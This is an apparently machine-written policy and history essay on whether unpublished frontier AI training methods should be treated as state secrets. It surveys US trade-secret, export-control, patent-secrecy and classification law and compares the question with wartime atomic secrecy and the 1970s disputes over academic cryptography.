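# Secrecy of Frontier AI Algorithms: Should AI Breakthroughs Be Treated as State Secrets?

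## What would be kept secret, and by what legal means

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and, by extension, the few companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These companies do not publish everything they know about building AI. Some researchers, officials and company leaders argue that this unpublished knowledge matters so much to national security that governments should help keep it secret, or require secrecy by law, as the United States did with nuclear weapon designs. Others answer that the knowledge will not stay secret for long whatever governments do, or that secrecy would damage research, safety, public oversight and international stability.

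The dispute is now a practical one because the US government treats new AI models as a security matter. According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), President Trump signed an order in June 2026 after a preview of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos had far outpaced people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The order directs agencies to set up a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before any other organisation gets it. Agencies must also design a classified process for deciding which models qualify. The order rules out compulsory clearance. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, said "every day counts" in the AI race when he praised the shorter period.

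That framework concerns finished models. Whether the government should also guard the methods behind them is a separate question. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), called for both more protection and more disclosure in testimony to Congress in May 2025, which CSET published. She said that the government has a critical security interest in protecting AI companies' trade secrets and another in monitoring what the companies are building, and that it can pursue both.

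### Weights and insights

The three inputs to an AI model are compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run the model, which in practice requires access to many specialised chips. Data is what the model learns from. For the largest systems, this is trillions of words of text, plus smaller collections that people write or grade by hand. Algorithms are the methods that turn compute and data into a working system. Training produces the model weights, which are the numbers the model has learned. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies the file can run the model.

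*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a study from the American policy research institute RAND, defines an algorithmic insight as a technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. People in the field also call an unpublished insight an algorithmic secret. The definition covers both the idea and the practical knowledge needed to implement it, but excludes weights, raw datasets and common knowledge in machine learning.

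Model weights and algorithmic insights pose different security problems. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, puts the weights file of a leading model at several terabytes, which makes it possible but not trivial to steal. A company can keep such a file on a few servers and monitor the data leaving them. An algorithmic secret, she told the senators, is often only a few sentences long, perhaps only one, and a thief could copy it from an internal message. Researchers also take such secrets with them when they move to another employer or country.

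Stolen weights and stolen insights also benefit a thief differently. A thief can use stolen weights at once, without the research team, the months of work and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into them. A stolen insight is not a working model, but it improves every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments about which of its answers are better. A rival who had learned the technique before its publication would have had no model to deploy, but would have gained an advantage that compounded with each generation of models.

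Two published insights illustrate the kind of knowledge that would be kept secret. One is the mixture-of-experts design. In an ordinary neural network, every piece of text passes through all the weights, the numbers the network has learned. A mixture-of-experts network contains many smaller networks, called "experts", and a router that picks a few of them for each piece of text. If the router picks two of 64 experts, the model stores the weights of all 64 but runs only two at each step. It can therefore often perform better than an ordinary network that uses the same amount of compute.

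The other is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It starts from a model that can already write text. The developer gives the model mathematics problems with known solutions, or programming tasks with tests, and has it attempt each one many times. A program checks the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. No person has to grade anything, so the developer can repeat the cycle on a very large scale, and the model gets better at working through long problems.

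Each of these ideas can be described in a short paragraph, but making one work takes far longer. For instance, a router in a mixture-of-experts network tends to send most of the text to the same few experts unless engineers find a way to spread the load. Some of this skill is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work and which documents do not fully convey. Insights also vary widely in size. At one extreme, researchers found that adding the words "let's think step by step" to a question can change how some models answer; at the other, a complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Larger insights are harder to steal, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. The transformer, for example, the 2017 design behind today's language models, is compact enough that it could have leaked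 through an overheard phone call.

### The argument for state secrecy

The case for making such insights state secrets rests on four premises:

1. Leadership: better algorithms go a long way towards deciding who leads in AI.
2. Non-publication: the algorithms that matter most from now on will be unpublished ones.
3. Containment: companies and governments can keep these algorithms from rivals for long enough to matter.
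4. Net gain: the benefit of keeping them secret exceeds the cost.

The argument depends on all of them. Even decisive algorithms might not be worth classifying if a rival will work them out within a few months.

Estimates of algorithmic progress support the leadership premise. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Over a year that is a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, which they round to three. A developer whose algorithms are a year out of date therefore needs about three times as many chips to keep up. The physical compute used to train frontier models has also grown about fivefold a year. Effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, has therefore grown by a factor of roughly 3 × 5 = 15 a year.

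This estimate measures the value of all algorithmic progress, much of which was published openly, including the transformer. It therefore doesn't show how much of that progress a country could keep to itself, which depends on withholding publication and stopping the ideas from spreading.

A secret loses its value when a better method replaces it or when someone else discovers it independently. According to the RAND study, some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others might do so for years. Outsiders may be unable to detect a subtle training trick, but anyone who uses a model that reasons at length before it answers can see the general idea. Toner warns against policy that assumes Chinese advances rest only on theft, because Chinese AI scientists are innovative. Secrecy at American laboratories cannot prevent them from making the same discoveries themselves.

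Experts disagree most about whether secrecy would do more good than harm. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues decline to say which insights should be protected, and call the choice between spreading and controlling them highly contested. Toner thinks one of the feared harms is avoidable, because little of what the public and the government most need to know overlaps with trade secrets. They mainly need to know the results of safety tests, the goals developers train their models to pursue, why developers think their precautions are sufficient, and how far AI is already automating AI research. A company could disclose all this and still keep its training methods secret. That seems right for trade secrecy, where the company decides what to withhold. It is less clear that this information would still be disclosed if officials with the power to classify it made that decision.

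People who oppose a race to build advanced AI may also want its algorithms kept secret. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that fears human extinction from advanced AI. They consider a US national project to race for such systems unacceptably dangerous. Yet their list of open research questions includes how developers could secure algorithmic secrets and how governments could promote this, and they return to the subject in their plans for a worldwide halt. Secrecy matters there because a halt is difficult to enforce if the methods for building a dangerous system are in circulation.

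The cases that follow test each of these premises. They also depend on what the law allows a government to do, which is less than the phrase "state secret" suggests.

### From trade secrets to classification

US law provides four main ways to keep an AI breakthrough secret. They appear below in order of how much control over disclosure they take from the person or company that made the discovery, starting with the least. Prison terms follow a different order, since a wilful breach of export controls can bring up to 20 years and a breach of a patent secrecy order up to two.

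AI companies already rely on trade-secret law. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information qualifies as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and if it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The owner can sue anyone who obtains the information by theft, bribery or breach of a duty of confidence. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes such theft a crime, with heavier penalties if the thief intends to benefit a foreign government. Toner notes that in January 2026 the former Google employee Linwei Ding became the first person convicted under that act on charges related to AI.

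Trade-secret law deliberately leaves large gaps in protection. It allows independent discovery and reverse engineering, which means working out how a product was made by studying it. Under the 2016 act, a judge may forbid a departing researcher to use particular secrets, but may not stop the researcher from taking a new job, or attach conditions to that job merely because of what the researcher knows. Above all, the secret belongs to the company, so trade-secret law gives the government no say if the company decides to publish it.

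Export controls give the government a limited legal means of keeping algorithms secret. The Commerce Department's export regulations cover technology as well as goods, and "technology" includes the know-how needed to develop or produce a controlled item. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. The rules can apply even when nothing crosses a border. If someone in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign national there, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". Permanent residents and people with asylum do not count as foreign nationals under this rule. A release can happen through a conversation or by letting a colleague look at a screen. At a laboratory that recruits internationally, a control on a training method would therefore limit which employees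 could attend meetings about it.

However, the regulations generally do not apply to information that is already published, meaning that the public can get it and is free to pass it on, or to the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. Some encryption software is an exception. Export controls therefore mainly restrict know-how that its owner already wants to keep private, and an owner who wants to avoid them can often do so by publishing the method.

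Secrecy orders close that way out, but only for inventors who apply for a patent. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If the head of an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. Each order lasts up to a year and can be renewed. An order can cover an invention in which the government has no stake, and the inventor may then claim compensation. Patenting an invention normally makes it public, so a company that wants to keep a training method to itself has good reason not to file, and without an application the Patent Office cannot issue an order.

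Classification, the government's formal marking of information as secret, is the most restrictive of these legal means. An official assigns one of three levels, Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to how much damage disclosure could do. Only people with a clearance and a need to know may have the information. Employees and contractors who disclose it can be reprimanded, lose access or be dismissed, and may also be prosecuted under criminal statutes such as the Espionage Act.

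### Research that the government did not pay for

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules for classification, which are still in force. In August 2026, the Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), from the National Archives, named the order as the one that defines those rules. This shows that no successor has replaced the order, though individual clauses may have changed since President Obama signed it.

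An official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have the authority to classify. Disclosure must threaten damage to national security that the official can identify or describe. The information must fall within one of eight broad subject categories, which include cryptology, the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security. It must also be "owned by, produced by or for, or … under the control of" the US government.

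The last condition matters most for AI. Suppose a company's researchers, paid by the company and using its computers, find a training method that halves the cost of a frontier model. The method might well satisfy the other three conditions, but no official could classify it under the order, however dangerous its disclosure, because the government does not own or control it and did not produce or commission it. The same would hold if a company's AI system found a flaw in a widely used cipher, even though cryptology is on the order's list of subjects.

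Once the government is involved, it may be able to classify some information about a model but not other, closely related information. If a federal agency tests a company's model, it can classify the test results because it produced them, but it can't classify the company's training method. If the agency pays for research under a contract, the results are produced for the government, so they can be classified too. The order also requires contractors and grantees who find information that seems to need classification to protect it and send it to the appropriate agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

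The order defines 47 terms, but "control" is not one of them, so how broadly it could be read is uncertain. A government that took a seat in a company's management, or set the security rules for its laboratories, might claim control of what the researchers there discover. The company could fairly reply that regulating a firm is not the same as controlling its knowledge.

Other clauses would make it hard for an official to classify AI research in bulk. Basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security must stay unclassified, and so must information whose need for classification is in significant doubt. Officials may not classify information to restrain competition, so a company's wish to stay ahead of its competitors is not a valid reason. An algorithmic insight may lose its value within months, but if an official cannot name an earlier date, classification lasts ten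 years by default and sometimes 25. A leak does not automatically end classification. Officials are supposed to release information that no longer needs protection, but until they do, American researchers with clearances could still be barred from discussing a method that engineers elsewhere discuss freely.

The US government could therefore classify privately funded AI research only if it bought, commissioned or gained control of the research, or if Congress passed a new law. The Atomic Energy Act is a precedent for such a law. Executive Order 13526 leaves atomic secrets to that act, which is the source of the doctrine that some information is "born secret", whoever creates it.

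## Atomic secrecy in the United States, 1939 to 1979

Before Congress wrote atomic secrecy into law, physicists tried to keep their own research secret. Advocates of AI secrecy often cite this effort as a precedent, because a few scientists saw the danger before any government did and withheld results that might have helped Nazi Germany.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had escaped the Nazis, began to worry about the problem in 1933, when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron breaks up an atomic nucleus and releases more neutrons that break up further nuclei. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. The historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that Szilard proposed in 1935 to share dangerous results only with nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries.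 Leading British physicists thought, correctly, that the chain reaction he then had in mind would not work, and they disliked the idea of scientific secrecy.

In January 1939 Szilard learned that scientists in Germany had split the uranium nucleus. If this process, called fission, released neutrons, a chain reaction might be possible after all, and he wanted to keep that from the German government. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York, answered "Nuts!" In reminiscences printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled that Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10 per cent and called it remote. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Fermi thought caution meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant preparing for it.

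Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work on fission, but told him only that a cable about secrecy might follow. No cable came for weeks, and in March Joliot's team published the finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing but had asked *Physical Review* to hold their papers back. At the end of March, Szilard's circle proposed a plan to the French. Physicists would still send papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Prominent British physicists and a research group in Washington agreed, as did the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, though he had doubts.

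Joliot refused. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, his team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. He also thought that copies would reach Germany anyway and that the secret was already out, because an American news service had reported in February that the Washington group had seen neutrons from uranium. Those neutrons were a harmless side effect. A mistake at Columbia also helped end the plan. Rabi found that a physicist in Illinois knew the results and concluded that they had spread, but Szilard had told the physicist in confidence. Columbia then released its papers.

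In April, Joliot's team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research followed in both countries.

A second attempt, in 1940, succeeded. Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor and asked Fermi not to publish a new measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. Fermi lost his temper, but the physicist who oversaw their work at Columbia took Szilard's side. In May, Louis Turner at Princeton agreed to hold back a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element suitable for a bomb, later named plutonium. On 15 June, *Physical Review* printed a letter by two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had observed the first step of that process without seeing its connection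 to a bomb. Other physicists protested, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee before publication, with a promise that withheld papers would eventually appear under their original dates. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without any government involvement.

### The disputed graphite measurement

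Whether this secrecy hindered Germany depends largely on the carbon measurement. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe tested graphite and concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. The German programme used heavy water and never had enough of it.

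Weart thought in 1976 that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a stronger claim in *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 essay series on AI. He says that the Germans had no American figure to check Bothe's against, and that their choice of heavy water "ultimately doomed" their effort. The physicist Bruce Cameron Reed also wrote in *Piles of piles* (2020) that Bothe's experiment had profound consequences.

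*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) casts doubt on this account by recalculating the results from the wartime reports. A German colleague of Bothe's had calculated that a carbon reactor could work only if the carbon's absorption was no higher than 7.8 millibarns. Bothe measured 9.2 for his graphite, or 7.7 when corrected with modern constants. The figure for pure carbon is only about 3.2. Most of the difference came from traces of boron, and Bothe's graphite contained more boron than any that Fermi's team considered. Bothe was therefore wrong about carbon but right that the graphite available to him was unsuitable.

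Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron in April 1941. The German army knew of his finding when it reviewed the programme in February 1942, but judged purer carbon practically impossible to produce. American researchers solved the same problem only after finding an exceptionally pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania in the winter of 1941–42. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had ended in January 1940. Even the withheld American figure, 3.0 millibarns, was probably accurate only by luck, because Fermi's graphite was impure and a correct measurement of it should have given a higher number.

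Publication would have told the Germans that carbon itself was suitable and might have made them look harder for a purer supply, but it would not have given them one. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, also judge that heavy water was the right choice for Germany, so Reed has moved away from the older view. They date the choice to May 1940, whereas Park and colleagues put the rejection of graphite in February 1942. If the earlier date is right, a published American result would have had hardly any time to influence the choice.

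The leak through McMillan and Abelson's letter gives a second reason to doubt that secrecy decided the outcome. According to Popp and colleagues, German scientists learned from the letter that a long-lived new element formed in irradiated uranium, which pointed to the plutonium route to a bomb. They did not turn this into a bomb project, and never worked out how an atomic bomb would function. Szilard could not have known any of this in 1940. Given the danger he saw then, withholding the results was a sensible precaution, even without evidence that it stopped a German bomb.

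### What reached the Soviet Union

Secrecy can reveal information. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as an army lieutenant, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from foreign scientific journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging that the Soviet Union build one too. Scientific Russia's short biographical note *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* adds that the army recalled him from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work.

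Moscow had received a warning before Flerov's letter. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, explains that a British report on the feasibility of a bomb reached Moscow through a spy in October 1941. Nobody acted on it. German troops were advancing on the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942, after receiving intelligence about German work. Flerov's letter was therefore at most one of several prompts, though his reasoning was correct.

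Soviet physicists were also making progress on their own. In 1941, before the German invasion interrupted their work, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that about 10 kilograms of uranium might be enough for a bomb. They started from a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, had published after wondering whether he should. Peierls and Otto Frisch had used the same paper to reach a similar conclusion, which led to the British report.

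The most important Soviet source was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who joined the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos from Britain. He passed on the design for implosion, in which explosives around a ball of plutonium squeeze it until it detonates. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, decided to follow the American path, according to The New York Review of Books. A review of Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* calls the device the Soviet Union tested on 29 August 1949 "Fuchs's recipe".

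In August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the US government disclosed much about its atomic program in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, an official history by the physicist Henry Smyth. It described the scientific background and named the methods that had worked for making plutonium and enriching uranium, but left out the design of the bomb. The Soviet Union published a Russian translation in 1946. For Kurchatov, who already had secret reports, it probably served mainly as confirmation, but Soviet engineers without access to intelligence could learn from it which approaches were worth pursuing.

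The bombing itself also showed every government that an atomic bomb could work, and no limit on scientific publication could have hidden that. Until then the Soviet project had employed perhaps a thousand people. According to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet atomic industry*, Stalin made it a high-priority industrial effort only after Hiroshima, and on 20 August 1945 he set up a special committee to run it.

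### How much time the secrets saved

Most estimates of the time espionage saved the Soviet bomb project run from a few months to about two years. Flerov said it had saved "maybe one or two years at most", in an interview recounted in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* gives a recent estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs's contribution. Holloway thought stolen secrets saved months or even years, according to the Carnegie Corporation (1995). The New Statesman (2019) gives Fuchs much of the credit for the 1949 test, which is compatible with these figures, since without him the test might still have taken place in 1950 or 1951. In 1946, American intelligence expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953.

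Such a delay matters more in a short contest than in a long one. History Today calls it insignificant compared with decades of nuclear confrontation. But the same delay might be decisive if one side could gain a lasting advantage within a year or two, and the strongest case for AI secrecy is based on expecting a similarly short contest.

Copying took years even with Fuchs's help, partly because documents could not supply everything the Soviet project needed. Soviet scientists later acknowledged that intelligence had kept them from following false trails, but said it had left them many questions to solve. They had to make their own explosives, reactors and plutonium. The Soviet Union got some of the missing knowledge from German specialists, about 200 of whom it brought back after the war. One of them, Nikolaus Riehl, became a key figure at the plant that made uranium metal and received the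 country's highest civilian honour after the 1949 test.

The other obstacle was uranium. In August 1945 the Soviet leadership did not know where it would find enough. Holloway recounts that Khariton helped find 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and that Kurchatov thought this had saved a year on the first experimental reactor. By some estimates, espionage saved about the same amount of time on the whole project. By 1951 the programme involved more than 600,000 people, roughly half of them in mining or in the search for uranium.

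General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, tried to deny the Soviet Union uranium. In December 1945 he claimed that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium. The following year the Soviet Union found large uranium deposits in the part of Germany it occupied, and eventually it had all it needed.

### The law of Restricted Data

After the war, Congress replaced voluntary censorship with law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a legal category called Restricted Data, and the Act of 1954 kept it while opening nuclear power to private companies. The 1954 Act applies the term to all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that the government has removed from the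 category.

The definition of Restricted Data does not mention who produced the data or who paid for the work, and this is the basis of the born-secret doctrine. Unlike ordinary classified information, Restricted Data needs no decision by an official to be secret. *AI “Born Secret”?*, an analysis by Zhang and Henderson published by Princeton University, explains that such data is secret from the moment it exists. The rule applies even to an undergraduate who works the data out alone. In 1976 a Princeton student, John Aristotle Phillips, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work.

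Prosecutors must still prove that the person intended to injure the United States or had reason to believe that someone would use the data to injure it. The Attorney General can also ask a court for an injunction before the disclosure, as the government did in 1979.

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland called "The H-Bomb Secret: How we got it – why we're telling it". Morland, who had no security clearance, had pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works from interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees and from other open sources. The government accepted that much of this information was public, but argued that the article was dangerous because it combined ideas "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, somewhat reluctantly granted a preliminary injunction.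 He thought that blocking the article by mistake would restrict free speech, but that publication might contribute to nuclear war if he was wrong to allow it.

The order did not keep the information secret. While the magazine's appeal was pending, Charles Hansen, a computer programmer with an interest in nuclear weapons, described a similar design in a letter to a senator. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter in September. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

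Because the case ended there, no higher court decided whether the First Amendment allows the government to forbid private citizens to publish facts they have assembled themselves. Warren's ruling binds no other court. A law that made privately discovered AI methods secret from birth would raise the same unsettled question.

### The Atomic Energy Act and AI models

The Act may already apply to some of what AI models produce. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that gives instructions for a nuclear weapon could well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled them from public sources as Morland did. Officials who suspect this could subpoena the developer for information. Developers might find it hard to plead ignorance, since Warren treated the magazine's "reason to believe" as established once the government had shown that the information was potentially harmful. A company that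 has publicly warned of nuclear risks from its models would find it even harder.

They distinguish two cases. If a company keeps a model's weights on its own servers, it can filter the answers, and perhaps only a forbidden answer would count as Restricted Data. If anyone can download the weights and retrieve the nuclear information from them, the weights themselves might be secret as soon as training puts the information in them.

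This reading is plausible but untested. It depends heavily on Warren's preliminary ruling, and on courts treating a model's answer as a communication by the developer. Zhang and Henderson themselves wonder whether restricting information is still the right approach if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets.

Even if courts accepted their argument, the government would not gain control over AI algorithms, because the Act covers only data about nuclear weapons, nuclear material and nuclear energy. A better way to route text through a mixture-of-experts network falls outside those subjects, even if a model built with it could help someone design a bomb. To make such a method born secret, Congress would have to define a new category. Congress could define nuclear data by a few subjects with limited civilian use, but the same AI training method may improve a medical model, a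 coding assistant and a weapons system. A definition broad enough to include the important methods would also include much of ordinary computer science.

In December 2024, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen described meetings he had held with Biden administration officials in Washington that spring. He told the journalist Bari Weiss, on her podcast *Honestly*, that the officials said the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI if it decided to. This is one participant's account of private meetings. President Biden's published order on AI, from October 2023, required developers to report very large training runs and the results of safety tests, but did not classify their methods. The comparison with physics is also too broad, since Restricted Data covers particular nuclear subjects and physicists went on publishing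 in most of their field. The government's dispute with academic cryptographers is a closer precedent for restricting mathematics.

### Whether chips can play the part of uranium

Secrecy has never been the only barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. A country with a complete bomb design still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only large and expensive facilities can produce in quantity. Governments can therefore guard and inspect the material even after the knowledge has spread. Phillips hoped his bomb design would show that if a student could produce one, the government needed stronger safeguards on plutonium.

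Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium in AI. Few companies can make them, and the United States restricts their export. A rival that learned an algorithmic secret but lacked chips would be in roughly the same position as Soviet scientists with Fuchs's bomb design but no uranium.

However, better algorithms reduce the number of chips a rival needs. Better bomb designs also saved nuclear material. Popp and colleagues note that the implosion bomb needed about a tenth as much as the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima. But every design still needs some fissile material, and nobody has found a way to halve the amount every few months. RAND cites a halving time of eight months for the compute needed to train a language model of a given capability. At that rate, a rival with an eighth of the compute a model needs today could train an equally capable one after three halvings, or two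 years, if it kept up with the algorithms. This strengthens the case for secrecy where chip controls are in force, because rivals who learn the new methods can manage with fewer chips. It also means that chip controls lose much of their effect if the secrets leak or other researchers find them independently.

Each new bomb needs its own plutonium or enriched uranium, but a trained model can be copied. Someone who steals the weights needs only enough chips to run the model, far fewer than training required. Guarding chips therefore protects less against a stolen model than guarding plutonium does against a stolen bomb design.

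## The US government and academic cryptography, 1970 to 2000

Anyone who understands a good cipher can run it on an ordinary computer, so governments can't control encryption by restricting a scarce physical input, as they can with uranium or advanced chips. A government that wants to keep strong encryption from its adversaries can only restrict the mathematics, the software or the products that use it. The US government tried all three between the 1970s and 2000. The resulting dispute is the closest precedent for restricting AI algorithms, and the background to the undisclosed cryptographic discoveries of December 2026.

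### Public-key cryptography, discovered twice

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, the secret information used to scramble and unscramble the text. They had to send the key by courier or some other safe route, which was slow and expensive for a network with thousands of users. Public-key cryptography removes this step by giving each person two keys. Anyone can use a person's public key to encrypt a message to them, but only the matching private key can decrypt it.

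The best-known version, RSA, works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while nobody knows a quick way for an ordinary computer to recover them from their product. Suppose the recipient chooses the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, together with the exponent 3. To send the number 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 31. The recipient raises 31 to a private exponent, 7, and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. The 7 works because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, and an eavesdropper needs the two primes to calculate that 20. Because a number as small as 33 is easy to factor, real products have hundreds of digits.

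James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed in January 1970 that public-key encryption was possible in principle. In November 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical version, essentially the same as RSA. Malcolm Williamson described another method in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* in January 1974. GCHQ kept all this work secret.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography in November 1976, along with a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. The Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* confirms that they did not know of the earlier British work. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised RSA in 1977. *Scientific American* described RSA that August, and the MIT researchers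 received 7,000 requests for their technical report, according to Corrigan-Gibbs's (2014) history of the dispute.

The general idea therefore stayed secret for six years and ten months, and the RSA method for three years and nine months. GCHQ acknowledged its work only in December 1997, when Blaze's *secret history of the development of PK crypto* (1997) alerted other cryptographers to Ellis's account. For the 21 years before that, secrecy had mainly concealed who was first. The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography* reports that GCHQ released Ellis's two 1970 papers even later, to accompany a speech its director gave at MIT.

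Britain kept the technique secret for years but gained little from its lead, because GCHQ was still considering possible uses for it in December 1977.

Other cryptographic secrets lasted longer. In 1974 IBM researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers by comparing how they encrypt slightly different messages. They kept it secret at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects those of the US government. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the technique and published it around 1990. Known cases probably understate how long secrets can last, because a discovery that no outsider has repeated may still be secret.

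### The 1977 letter and the secrecy orders

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published the Stanford papers and planned a symposium with more of them. He warned that the IEEE and its authors might be breaking the law on arms exports, which also covered encryption. Meyer gave only a home address, but journalists discovered that he worked for the NSA. The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied trying to suppress academic work. Inman cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own initiative (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*).

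Stanford's lawyer concluded that neither the classification rules nor the Atomic Energy Act prevented researchers from publishing unclassified work on cryptography. He thought the Arms Export Control Act of 1976 might apply if a court read it broadly, but that a prosecution would face First Amendment objections. He advised Hellman's two graduate students not to present their own papers, because the university could defend a professor more easily. Hellman presented the papers for them in October while they stood beside him, and the government took no action. Hellman had earlier asked the NSA which topics to avoid, but its staff would not tell him, as Corrigan-Gibbs recounts.

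The government also used patent law. In October 1977 a foundation affiliated with the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office sent Davida a secrecy order. He could face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the principles of his invention to anyone except federal agents. The order did not explain why it was issued, how long it would last, or whether he could appeal. After public protests, the government withdrew it in June 1978. The foundation never used the formal appeal procedure. *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* (1978) attributes the withdrawal to approaches by the university's administration.

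Three engineers in Seattle who hoped to sell an inexpensive voice scrambler received a similar order. According to the NSA history discussed in Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), Inman had requested it after deciding to "err on the side of national security". The inventors spoke to a *Science* reporter, and a senator requested a hearing for them. They never got one, but the government lifted the order in October 1978. Reason's *Data Privacy* quotes the NSA's explanation that the dangers were "less severe than originally perceived". In both cases, publicity and political contacts, rather than the legal procedure, got the order lifted.

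Secrecy orders are still common, though few now apply to private inventors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* cites Patent Office figures showing 6,471 orders in force at the end of September 2024, including 356 new ones that year. The video *Your patent sucks* gives a total of 6,543 for fiscal 2025 and counts 18 new orders on private inventors that year. Most orders cover work by the government or its contractors. The NSA sponsored only two of the new orders in 2024 and none in the four years before. The Federation's *Invention Secrecy* explains that some orders only restrict exports and permit other business uses, while the strictest require secure storage and forbid all disclosure.

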